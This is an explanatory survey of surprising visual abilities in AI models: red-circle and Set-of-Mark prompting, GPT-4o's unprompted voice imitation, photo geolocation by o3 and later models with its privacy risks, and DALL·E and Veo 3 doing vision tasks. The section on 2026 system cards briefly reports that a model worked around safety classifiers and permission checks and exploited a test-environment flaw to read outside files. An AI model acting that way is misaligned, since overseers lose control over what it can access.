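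So GPT-4V had already picked up the procedure from one example, and its second attempt differed in finding the right part of the dial. A speedometer has only a few such halfway marks, so a lucky guess is quite possible. The team found the same pattern with a graph of petrol prices, where GPT-4V also needed two examples to answer correctly. This second case adds some evidence, but the team didn't run repeated trials or shuffle the examples, as later researchers did to check what a model learns from, and it left measuring the benefit of examples to others.

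### Arrows and circles

The researchers also found that GPT-4V could follow marks they drew on a picture. When they circled a beer bottle on a restaurant table, or pointed an arrow at it, the model described that bottle and could still mention the table around it. They also wrote questions on the pictures. They pointed arrows at one side and one angle of a drawn right-angled triangle, and GPT-4V calculated both.

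Giving the position in numbers worked less well. When the researchers gave the coordinates of a rectangle around the bottle, GPT-4V's answer strayed to a nearby napkin and water bottle. When they asked the model to produce coordinates for an object, it found roughly the right place but drew the box badly. A user who tried only coordinates would have concluded that GPT-4V was poor at relating words to places in a picture.

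*The Dawn of LMMs* calls the ability to understand drawn marks unique to GPT-4V. Five months earlier, *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) had reported something similar in CLIP, a much simpler model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text and does not write answers.

Suppose the task is to find "the dog behind the fence" in a picture with several animals. The researchers make one copy of the picture for each animal and draw a red circle around a different animal in each. CLIP scores every copy against the description, and the researchers choose

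$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \left[ s(i_a, q) - \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q' \in Q} s(i_a, q') \right]$$

Here $i_a$ is the picture with animal $a$ circled, $q$ is the description and $s$ is CLIP's score. The second term is the same picture's average score over $Q$, the set of all descriptions in the test. Subtracting it helps because some things, such as faces, match almost any description fairly well.

The usual method had been to cut out each part of the picture and score it separately. The researchers compared this with drawing red circles on the picture, by having CLIP match the names of birds' body parts to points in a photograph. CLIP got 26% right with cutouts and 58% with red circles, while guessing would get 8%. A circle leaves the rest of the bird visible, which probably helps CLIP tell a wing from a tail. The advantage was much smaller on RefCOCOg, a set of descriptions of objects in photographs.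 On one part of the set, circles scored 59.4%, while cutouts combined with hand-written rules about the objects' positions scored 59.3%.

Circles worked better than arrows, squares or crosses. Red worked slightly better than other colours, but colour made no more difference than the size of the circle.

### Where the response to circles came from

Shtedritski and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned about red circles from pictures in which people had drawn them. They searched six million images from a public collection that was part of CLIP's training data, and checked by hand the 10,000 most likely to contain marks. They found 70 marked images, or about 0.001% of the six million, though there may have been more among the images they did not check. At the same rate, CLIP's full training set of 400 million images would have contained a few thousand. OpenAI had therefore trained CLIP on marked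 pictures without setting out to teach it about marks.

The researchers call the ability emergent and compare it to arithmetic in the largest versions of GPT-3. On the bird test, the smallest CLIP model scored 19% and one with over three times as many parameters scored 48%. But even the smallest did better than guessing, and models in between had intermediate scores, so this looks more like a steady improvement than a sudden jump. The training data also mattered. An open model the same size as the one that scored 48% was trained on five times as many images but scored only 34%. The researchers suspect its makers filtered out marked pictures by preferring attractive ones.

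The researchers also asked CLIP to sort computer-generated faces into descriptions such as "honest man", "woman" or "thief". Drawing a red circle around the face raised the share that the best-performing version of CLIP matched to a criminal description from 64% to 81%. News outlets often circle suspects and missing people, and CLIP may have learned the association from their pictures. A bias test that used only ordinary photographs would have missed this effect.

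CLIP had been public for more than two years before researchers measured and published the effect of drawing a circle on an image, although anyone could have tried it earlier.

### Set-of-Mark prompting

In October 2023, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, extended the idea from one object to all of them:

1. A separate program divides the picture into regions, such as a laptop, a bottle and a table.
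2. Another step writes a number on each region, starting with the smallest and choosing a spot far from the region's edges, so that the numbers do not overlap.
3. The user asks GPT-4V for the number of, say, the laptop behind the beer bottle.
4. GPT-4V answers "6", and the program looks up the outline of region 6.

When the regions of an image are numbered, GPT-4V can point to an exact area by writing a single number. On RefCOCOg, it found 86.4% of the objects this way, compared with 25.7% when asked for coordinates. The researchers also compared it with specialised systems on other tasks. The measures differ between rows, but 100 is always the best possible score.

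| Task | GPT-4V with marks | Strongest specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object (RefCOCOg) | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCOg) | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Matching phrases to objects (Flickr30K) | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Naming marked regions (COCO) | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| Following objects through a video (DAVIS) | 78.8 | 75.6 |

Jianwei Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V with marks outperforms the best fine-tuned systems on RefCOCOg. Its 0.3-point lead in finding objects is too small to support this, because they tested it on only 177 descriptions and the lead amounts to about half an answer. The other system's score also comes from the full dataset. The comparison for outlining objects is fairer because both systems were tested on the same pictures.

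However, the outlines came from a program that its developers had trained to divide pictures into regions. On Flickr30K, GPT-4V chose among boxes proposed by Grounding DINO, the system that outperformed it. These results show that GPT-4V could match a description to a numbered region, which is only part of what the specialised systems do. Not all of the rise from 25.7% to 86.4% is due to the marks, since choosing from a list is easier than producing coordinates. Giving GPT-4V the same regions as a list of coordinates would separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having a list to choose from.

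Even so, the improvement is large and required no further training. The researchers had no programmatic access to GPT-4V and submitted the images by hand through ChatGPT, so an ordinary subscriber could have done the same. OpenAI's red teamers had reported that the model sometimes failed to recognise locations in an image. Some of that weakness evidently came from how people prompted it. OpenAI had finished training the model the year before, and its employees may have known about using marks, but the GPT-4V system card does not mention the technique.

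Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly read the same marks. The researchers call GPT-4V's success "mysterious" and guess that it comes from the model's size and from labelled diagrams in its training data. The training-data explanation resembles the one for CLIP, but nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4V's data to check it.

A model may also need examples before it follows marks. *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners* (Sun, Cui and colleagues, December 2023) presented Emu2, a model with 37 billion parameters. After seeing three pictures of signs with red circles, each captioned with the circled word, Emu2 read the circled word in a fourth. The paper reports that Emu2 struggled without examples, and that smaller models struggled too, but it shows selected pictures rather than scores. The need for examples may have little to do with circles, since Emu2 scored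 33.5% on the ordinary questions of VQAv2 without examples and 67.0% with four. This version of the model often needed examples just to know what to do.

### GPT-4o and exploratory testing

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepts text, sound, images and video, and can produce text, sound and images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company identified likely risks, asked red teamers to look for new ones as a regular stage of testing, turned the results into structured measurements and built safeguards. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, took part from March to June 2024.

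| Phase | Red teamers | Version of GPT-4o | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early version with text and sound | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Accepted images too, with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Produced images too, with better safeguards | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final version in the iPhone app | Spoken conversations in real time |

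The red teamers had access to versions still in development, so their findings could affect the training. In the last phase of testing, they could also use the product much as the public would. The year before, long conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot had brought out behaviour that short ones did not.

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o produces speech by continuing the conversation so far, much as a language model continues text. The conversation includes the user's voice, so more speech in that voice is a possible continuation.

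OpenAI already knew that such models could imitate voices, because it had built a separate system, Voice Engine, to generate them. It also used this ability to give GPT-4o its preset voices. OpenAI describes the imitation of users' voices as unintentional, but it may still have anticipated the ability.

Most of OpenAI's other speech tests could not have revealed the problem. The company used Voice Engine to read questions from existing text tests aloud and scored only the words of GPT-4o's answers, so a correct answer in the user's voice would have received full marks. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, and also that synthetic questions lack the background noise, interruptions and varied intonation of real conversations.

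It responded to the imitation in two ways. It trained GPT-4o on answers in the approved voices, and it built a separate classifier that monitors the sound as GPT-4o produces it and stops the output if the voice changes. The measurements concern this classifier:

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier caught every real voice change in the test (a recall of 1.0), and 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). Precision could be much lower in everyday use, where voice changes are rare. If half of the test conversations contained a voice change, a precision of 0.96 would mean a false alarm in about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, false alarms in everyday use would far outnumber real changes. OpenAI warns that the classifier may cut off too many conversations in languages other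 than English.

After discovering that GPT-4o could imitate users, OpenAI added a safeguard and published measurements of how well it worked. It published no figures for how often the model imitated users or how convincing the imitations were.

OpenAI dealt more fully with a related risk, that GPT-4o might identify people from their voices. It tested whether the model refused to do this and whether it would still identify the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98%, and correct answers about quotations rose from 70% to 83%.

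Several other findings remained anecdotal. Background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards, and the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a foreign accent. Some early users spoke to it as though they had formed a bond, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI planned to study such attachment further, since a few months of testing could not show how it would develop over a longer time.

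### System cards in 2026

By 2026, developers were testing far more of what their models do, but their tests with images were still fairly narrow. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports results from tests that OpenAI had introduced with an earlier product. These tests combine text and images in requests that the model should not fulfil, and measure whether its response is safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor. The scores help a reader judge one kind of misuse, but they don't show what new abilities Astra has with images.

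Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, does include tests of visual ability. Its multimodal section covers four benchmarks: Chartography, BenchCAD, OSWorld 2.0 and GDP.pdf. The models produce only text, so they cannot imitate a user's voice.

Anthropic also looked for behaviour that no benchmark covers by monitoring its employees' use of Mythos 5.1 and giving the model to outside testers. It found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and one tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. These findings concern the model's behaviour when carrying out tasks on a computer. The same methods could in principle uncover an unmeasured visual ability, but only if someone happened to give the model the right kind of picture.

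In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), outside evaluators criticise safety tests that cover only one kind of input or one threat. They tested seven models with text, with images and text together, and on image generation, and found that safety varied sharply. A combined evaluation like this can catch a model that is safe with text but not with images.

Early access also continues. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published comments from customers who had run their own tests before release. Such customers may try things that the developer did not, but a launch page is unlikely to include the failures they find. An outside publication, Understanding AI, was less favourable that week, writing in *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* that neither company's models were "all that good" at it.

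## Working out where a photograph was taken: CLIP, GPT-4V and o3

OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and OpenAI measured its ability to tell where a photograph was taken. OpenAI tested GPT-4V for the same ability before releasing it in 2023, and found the result fairly reassuring. In April 2025, users of a newer OpenAI model, o3, found that it could often identify locations much more precisely.

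### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a vector. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and teaches the encoders to work out which caption belongs to which image. For image $i$, the training minimises

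$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\kappa\, I_i \cdot T_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\kappa\, I_i \cdot T_j)}$$

Here $I_i$ is the image's vector, $T_j$ is the vector of caption $j$, and $\kappa$ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The product $I_i \cdot T_j$ is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

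Suppose a batch contains two pictures of trams, one captioned "tram in Lisbon" and the other "tram in Melbourne". To match each picture to its caption, CLIP has to detect something that differs between the two cities, such as the paving or the buildings. A caption with a place name thus trains the model to recognise the place. OpenAI also made such captions more likely by searching for images whose text contained any of 500,000 terms. These included the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, many of which must be names of cities and landmarks.

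The team had first trained a model to write each caption word by word. CLIP was instead trained to choose between whole captions, which is an easier task, and it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about 12 times as efficiently.

### Any label a user can write

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a list of labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each label into a vector, and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. This needs no further training. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on.

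A user can also locate photographs with CLIP by giving it labels such as "a photo taken in Portugal" and "a photo taken in Brazil". The precision depends partly on the labels, because CLIP can only choose among the places the user lists. A test that lists only countries cannot show whether the model can tell two cities apart.

OpenAI measured geolocation from the start, when it tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets. The other tasks included reading text and recognising actions in videos. Radford and colleagues count geolocation among the abilities CLIP acquired in training, and report that CLIP was often competitive with systems trained for a single task.

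*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) explains why such a list of tests can never be complete. An ordinary classifier has fixed categories, so its developer can check every one. CLIP's users can invent new categories, and the model gives some answer for all of them, so many of its abilities become clear "only after testing for them". The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, found that CLIP correctly named 59.2% of celebrity photographs when choosing from 100 names and 43.3% when choosing from 1,000. They considered these results surprisingly strong for a model that had learned the names from captions.

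The choice of labels also changes the mistakes CLIP makes. In another experiment, the labels for photographs of faces included words for criminals and animals. CLIP assigned one of these to 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%. Two testers could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model if only one of them included that label.

Their argument rules out complete testing, but a developer can still test for an ability it has already thought of. OpenAI had thought of geolocation by 2021, so the argument doesn't explain the later surprise about o3.

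### GPT-4V and the city limit

OpenAI used public datasets to test GPT-4V on what it called broad geolocation, such as naming the city in a photograph. It considered the ability useful to people searching for a place, but a threat to anyone who does not want others to know where they are. It found that in most cases GPT-4V could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city. OpenAI considered this somewhat reassuring because it made people less likely to find someone's precise location "via the model alone". It published no scores or distances.

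OpenAI's conclusion was less reassuring than it sounds. If the test asked only for a city, a model that also recognised the street would have scored no higher. The words "in most cases" allow for exceptions, which are the cases that matter most for privacy. Flamingo, for example, had already identified a New York street corner from a street sign. The conclusion also applied only to the model by itself, without web search or a program that enlarges parts of a picture.

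### What users found in o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. It trained both to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, according to their system card (OpenAI, 2025). While reasoning, they can crop or transform an image, search the web and run programs. Enlarging part of a photograph, such as a distant sign, can help because the vision encoder then uses its full capacity on that part.

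Users almost immediately began asking ChatGPT where photographs were taken. BGR (2025), a technology news site, reported the trend on 17 April and described the models zooming in on shop signs and menus. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reproduced a post from the same day by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick had removed the location data from a photograph before asking o3 about it, and he called its location guesses "very freaky".

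The programmer Simon Willison tried o3 that month and had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because the model otherwise used information from earlier conversations (Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*). Not everyone took such precautions, so some of the examples that people shared may have relied less on the picture than they seemed to. Another report, *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025), pointed out that the ability had existed for some time and that o3 might simply make it popular.

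The o3 system card reports no test of geolocation. OpenAI may have run one without publishing it, but readers could not have learned from the card that the model could locate photographs. The card does report that o3 refused to identify people in pictures in every ordinary case and in 95% of cases where the prompt was designed to get around the refusal. Outside red teamers also compared several models' answers about images and chose the least safe. They could have come across geolocation, but OpenAI published only overall ratings from the comparison.

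OpenAI soon presented the ability as a strength. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that on 20 May 2025 the company demonstrated o3 to people who work in geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), the analysis of imagery for military and similar purposes. The model placed a street scene in the right district in Bulgaria. It also used the kind of rabbit and the grass in a NASA picture to work out that the picture came from Cape Canaveral. OpenAI's speaker said that its models were "not explicitly trained on GEOINT workflows". They could still have been trained to locate photographs, as CLIP was indirectly through captions with place names. OpenAI's published description of o3's training data is too general to show what it contained.

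### Ordinary people and ordinary photographs

Early independent tests showed more modest results than the posts. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists that often has to locate photographs, gave 20 models 25 travel photographs each and compared them with Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), only a few ChatGPT models did better than Google Lens, and not by much. A version of o4-mini did best, and Bellingcat repeated the test two months later because new models had come out (GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*).

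Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, used photographs more like those people post of their own lives. They took 500 pictures in six areas of California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. For comparison, 268 people with little experience of geolocation tried the same task and could search the internet. The table shows how often each gave a usable address, how far off those addresses were, and how many of all the photographs it placed within 564 metres. Californian law treats a location that exact as sensitive personal information.

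| | Gave an address | Median error | Within 564 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |

GPT-4o's small median error is misleading because it covers only the few photographs for which the model gave an address, and those were probably the easiest. The other four models were clearly better than the non-experts, even though they left some photographs unanswered.

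OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4V would still have been roughly true of o3, since an error of 5.5 km usually means the right city or a neighbouring one. But it would not have been reassuring. A model that finds the precise place in one photograph out of seven fails to find it "in most cases", but that gives little protection to someone who has posted dozens of photographs.

By 2026, even small and cheap models did well at locating outdoor photographs. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and pictures that directly reveal the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within the same distances. The researchers used a multi-step procedure that they designed for the task, so these results show what a determined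 person could achieve, and someone asking a casual question would get less accurate answers.

Performance also differs greatly between regions, which these figures don't show. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, found that models scored 42.7% higher on street-level questions from YouTube, mostly about Europe and the Americas, than on those from a Chinese video site. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports a similar advantage for North America and Western Europe. A developer that tested mainly with American photographs would overestimate the risk for people in many other countries.

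### Champions and specialised systems

The best human players are much harder to beat. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a place in Google Street View and guess its location on a map. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top players, one of them the reigning world champion. The champion named the right country 97.3% of the time and the other two 96.7% and 90.0%, apparently on 150 scenes. On the full set of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2%, GPT-5 88.4%, and small open models between 58% and 69%.

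The models were worse at explaining their guesses. Talreja and colleagues compared each explanation with one that an expert wrote. Different experts' explanations scored 57 out of 100 for agreement with each other, while the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44 for agreement with the experts. The models often chose a place first and then justified it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. This is a reason to be cautious about o3's visible reasoning, which many users in 2025 took as an account of how it had found the place.

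Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models in November 2026, partly on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championships. The models could turn, zoom and move along the street, but had no access to the internet. A guess $d$ kilometres from the right place scores

$$S(d) = 5000\, e^{-10d/D}$$

where $D$ is about 14,917 km. A perfect guess therefore earns 5,000 points, and one that is 1,000 km off earns about 2,560. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km.

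The comparison is unfair to both sides in some ways. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they had a map, and counting the better of two guesses improved their results. The finals were broadcast, so the models might have seen these rounds during training. That probably made little difference, because the models ranked almost identically on 80 other places that the researchers chose themselves.

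Most people are far below the finalists' level. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience played 380 rounds, with average errors ranging from 1,720 to 3,751 km. The study concludes that leading models outperform non-experts. This is plausible, but six people are a small sample.

General models have also largely caught up with systems built to locate photographs. Talreja and colleagues judge the two to be about equal. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a specialised system and compares it with GPT-5.2 on a standard collection of photographs. GPT-5.2 placed more of them within 25 km (37.8% against 34.5%) but also made more large errors, placing 62.2% within 750 km against the specialised system's 72.0%.

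None of these comparisons includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the champions' lead may already be smaller or gone.

### What reasoning and tools add

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, yet it did almost as well as o3 on the Californian photographs. This suggests that o3's visible reasoning and zooming explain only part of its results. Improvements in the models' knowledge and image recognition must account for a good deal of the progress.

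Reasoning does help, however. Luo and colleagues changed only the prompt, so that GPT-4o reasoned about each picture before answering. It then gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 km, and placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres. This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before o3, so some of the ability that users discovered in o3 was already in the older model. Users had been less likely to see it because GPT-4o usually did not give a precise answer.

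Tools can raise or lower a model's score. Mao and colleagues gave models 40 steps to explore each place, then repeated the championship rounds under different conditions.

| Model | Standard test | Without moving along the street | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,646 | 4,551 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,100 | 2,388 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 2,668 | 3,999 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 3,939 | 0 |

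Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, nearly doubled its score with web search, mainly because it stopped declining to answer, but Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and never gave a valid answer. Most models did better when they could not move, because they wasted fewer steps. Qian and colleagues also found that web search had mixed effects. It improved street-level answers by 6.5% on average but made GPT-4o 13.2% less accurate at choosing the right country.

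Many low scores in these studies therefore reflect a failure to answer. In Mao and colleagues' own set of 80 places, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points over all the places but 4,324 over those where it guessed. It may have guessed only at the easier places, but its overall score clearly understates its ability.

Gemini 3 Flash is an even clearer case. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports that it placed 20.7% of photographs from a standard collection within 25 km, while Shi and colleagues report 58.5%. Nearly a third of Shi and colleagues' photographs came from the same collection, and they had removed the landmarks, which should have made the task harder. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation*, Gemini placed 29.2% of photographs within 2,000 km, while a much smaller open model placed 80.6%, so Gemini probably often failed to give a usable answer. A developer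 that relied on the 20.7% figure would have badly underestimated the model.

A geolocation result thus depends on the model's prompt, its tools and how often it declines to answer, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI's finding about GPT-4V may well have been correct in 2023, but a zoom tool or more time to reason could have made it outdated without any new visual training. Later models were also better trained.

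### Consequences for privacy

People could locate photographs long before these models existed. In 2019, a stalker in Japan found a singer's home with the help of her selfies. The models reduce the skill and time needed, and Shi and colleagues put the cost of their procedure at less than 20 US cents per photograph. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, compared the new models to an electric whisk that does the same job as a hand whisk more quickly, and added that someone still has to check the result (quoted by Willison). The change is convenient for journalists, but it weakens the protection that the difficulty of locating photographs gave people hiding from a violent former partner.

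The danger also depends on the text that accompanies a photograph. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), which studied photographs from South Korea, found that all the models it tested had difficulty locating them from the image alone. When a caption gave explicit information about the place, the best models located more than 45% of the photographs to within 1 km.

Developers could train their models to decline such requests, but it is hard to decide which ones. A tourist who wants to identify a square and a stalker who wants to find a house may ask the same question. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4 gave an address for about a quarter of the photographs or fewer, while o3 did so for four fifths. Instructing models to protect privacy blocked many harmless questions and still let some risky ones through. Llama Guard 4, a separate program that checks requests for harmful content, consistently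 rated the photographs as safe.

Shi and colleagues tried to protect the photographs themselves by using AI to alter a few small details that suggest a location, while keeping the picture much the same to a human viewer. Gemini 3 Flash placed 3.8% of the altered photographs within 1 km of their true location, compared with 25.7% of the originals. People would have to alter a picture before sharing it, so this cannot help with the many photographs already online.

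## Image and video generators that perform vision tasks: DALL·E and Veo 3

Image and video generators produce pictures, whereas vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text. Developers mostly judge the generators by how good the results look and how well they match the request. But a picture can also be an answer, such as a maze with the route drawn in. In January 2021 OpenAI reported that its image generator DALL·E could turn photographs into sketches, an ability the company had not expected. In September 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Veo 3, a video generator, could do dozens of vision tasks. As with GPT-3, people gave these models new tasks through the prompt alone.

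### A photograph above, a sketch below

DALL·E is a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produces images from captions, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021). *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) explains that a separate network first compresses each picture into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed set of 8,192. DALL·E then treats the caption and the picture as one sequence, with up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens. OpenAI trained it on 250 million captioned images from the internet to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model does with text.

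DALL·E generates image tokens row by row from the top left, so a user can supply the first rows and let the model continue from them. In OpenAI's experiment, the top 15 rows came from a photograph of a cat, and the caption was "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch at the bottom". DALL·E filled the remaining 17 rows with a sketch of a similar-looking cat.

Other captions got DALL·E to flip the picture upside down, remove the colour, or put the cat on a postage stamp. It could also change the colour of the animal alone, which requires telling the animal apart from its background. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign of rudimentary segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Researchers had previously built specialised systems to convert one image into another.

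OpenAI wrote that it "did not anticipate that this capability would emerge" and had done nothing in training to encourage it (quoted in The Next Web's *Here's how OpenAI's magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021)). The ability was therefore unanticipated in the strict sense, and OpenAI found it itself before the public could use the model. The paper that followed in February describes the ability more modestly, as working "at a rudimentary level" and "to a limited degree of reliability", and gives examples but no success rate.

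For each caption in its announcement, OpenAI had DALL·E generate 512 pictures and showed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. A single generated picture would usually have been worse than those examples.

DALL·E's training data may have included examples similar to this task. Some pictures on the web show a photograph next to a drawing of it, or the same product in several colours, and training on such pictures with captions describing them would help a model learn the task. OpenAI did not release the full dataset, so outsiders could not check whether it contained such examples.

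### The missing corner

The discovery led OpenAI to try DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of figures that follow a pattern, with the bottom-right figure missing. This suits DALL·E because it can redraw any rectangle of an image that extends to the bottom-right corner. OpenAI reported that DALL·E often solved puzzles that continued a simple pattern or required basic geometry.

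DALL·E did worse when OpenAI inverted the colours of the puzzles, "suggesting its capabilities may be brittle in unexpected ways", as quoted by The Next Web. Inverting the colours leaves the pattern unchanged, so a system that had worked out the rule should do equally well. DALL·E was probably relying partly on how such figures usually look.

### A first frame and an instruction

Veo 3 can take a picture as the first frame of a video and generate what happens next. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used this ability to test Veo on vision tasks. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, had it generate an eight-second video at 24 frames per second, and read the answer from the frames.

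To detect edges, for example, the researchers asked for all edges to turn into black outlines and for the objects to fade away. A program compared the resulting frame with outlines that people had drawn. In the maze test, a red circle had to slide along a white path to a green circle. A program tracked the red circle through the video and rejected any attempt in which it crossed a wall or the green circle moved.

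The study used 18,384 videos. For 62 of its tasks, the researchers generated 12 videos per task and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture all 12 times, solved a small Sudoku eight times and led a mouse through a maze twice. It coloured a black-and-white picture and popped numbered bubbles in order only once each. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success as a sign that the model has the ability. This standard is generous, because one success in 12 could be luck on some of these tasks.

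They measured seven further tasks more systematically, and the table shows results for five of them. The first four results are for the best of ten attempts, and the last is for a single attempt with the most successful of ten prompts. Nano Banana is Google's image editor.

| Task | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges (1 is perfect) | Lower | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised system |
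| Segmenting objects (1 is perfect) | Lower | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, higher for the specialised SAM 2 |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | About chance | 93% | – |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 14% | 78% | Nano Banana equal or better |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | Much lower | 48% for shapes, 68% for random patterns | Nano Banana much lower |

Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, which Google had released only months earlier, but specialised systems still did better at perception. Part of the gap in edge detection comes from the test's human annotations, which left out real details that Veo 3 outlined, such as leaves and tyre treads. The segmentation test was easy, though, with only one to three large objects in each picture.

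Veo 3 failed at some tasks. In a test of visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size to a new object, but it did worse than chance with reflections and rotations. When asked for a depth map, in which brightness shows how far away each point is, it could do little more than separate the foreground from the background. It also generated a video of a golf ball passing through a vase neck that was too narrow for it.

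Wiedemer and colleagues worked for the company that made Veo 3, but they tested the public version and published their measurements two months after its release. The Veo team may have known about some of these abilities earlier.

### Ten attempts, a rewritten prompt and familiar videos

Counting the best of ten attempts can make an unreliable model look good. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

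$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solved each maze on 14% of attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts. Veo 3's average for a single attempt must have been at least 14%, and was probably higher, since some mazes are easier than others. Allowing ten attempts affects the animal test even more. The pictures contain between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and ten guesses include the right number 69% of the time, which makes Veo 3's 93% less impressive.

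For some tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues also took the best frame from anywhere in the video. Ten videos contain 1,920 frames, and a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which is best. They therefore also report results for the last frame, but these can understate Veo's ability because it tends to keep animating a scene after solving the task. One remedy was to ask for a spinning colour wheel in a corner, which gave the model something to move while the rest of the picture stayed still.

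"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" argues that its scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because a better prompt might always exist. The prompt does affect the results. With the least successful of the ten prompts for each type of pattern, Veo completed only 8% of the symmetrical shapes and 4% of the random patterns. Segmentation improved from 0.66 to 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, perhaps because green screens are common in videos. But a low score on a single attempt with an ordinary prompt still fairly describes what most users would get, even if the model is capable of more.

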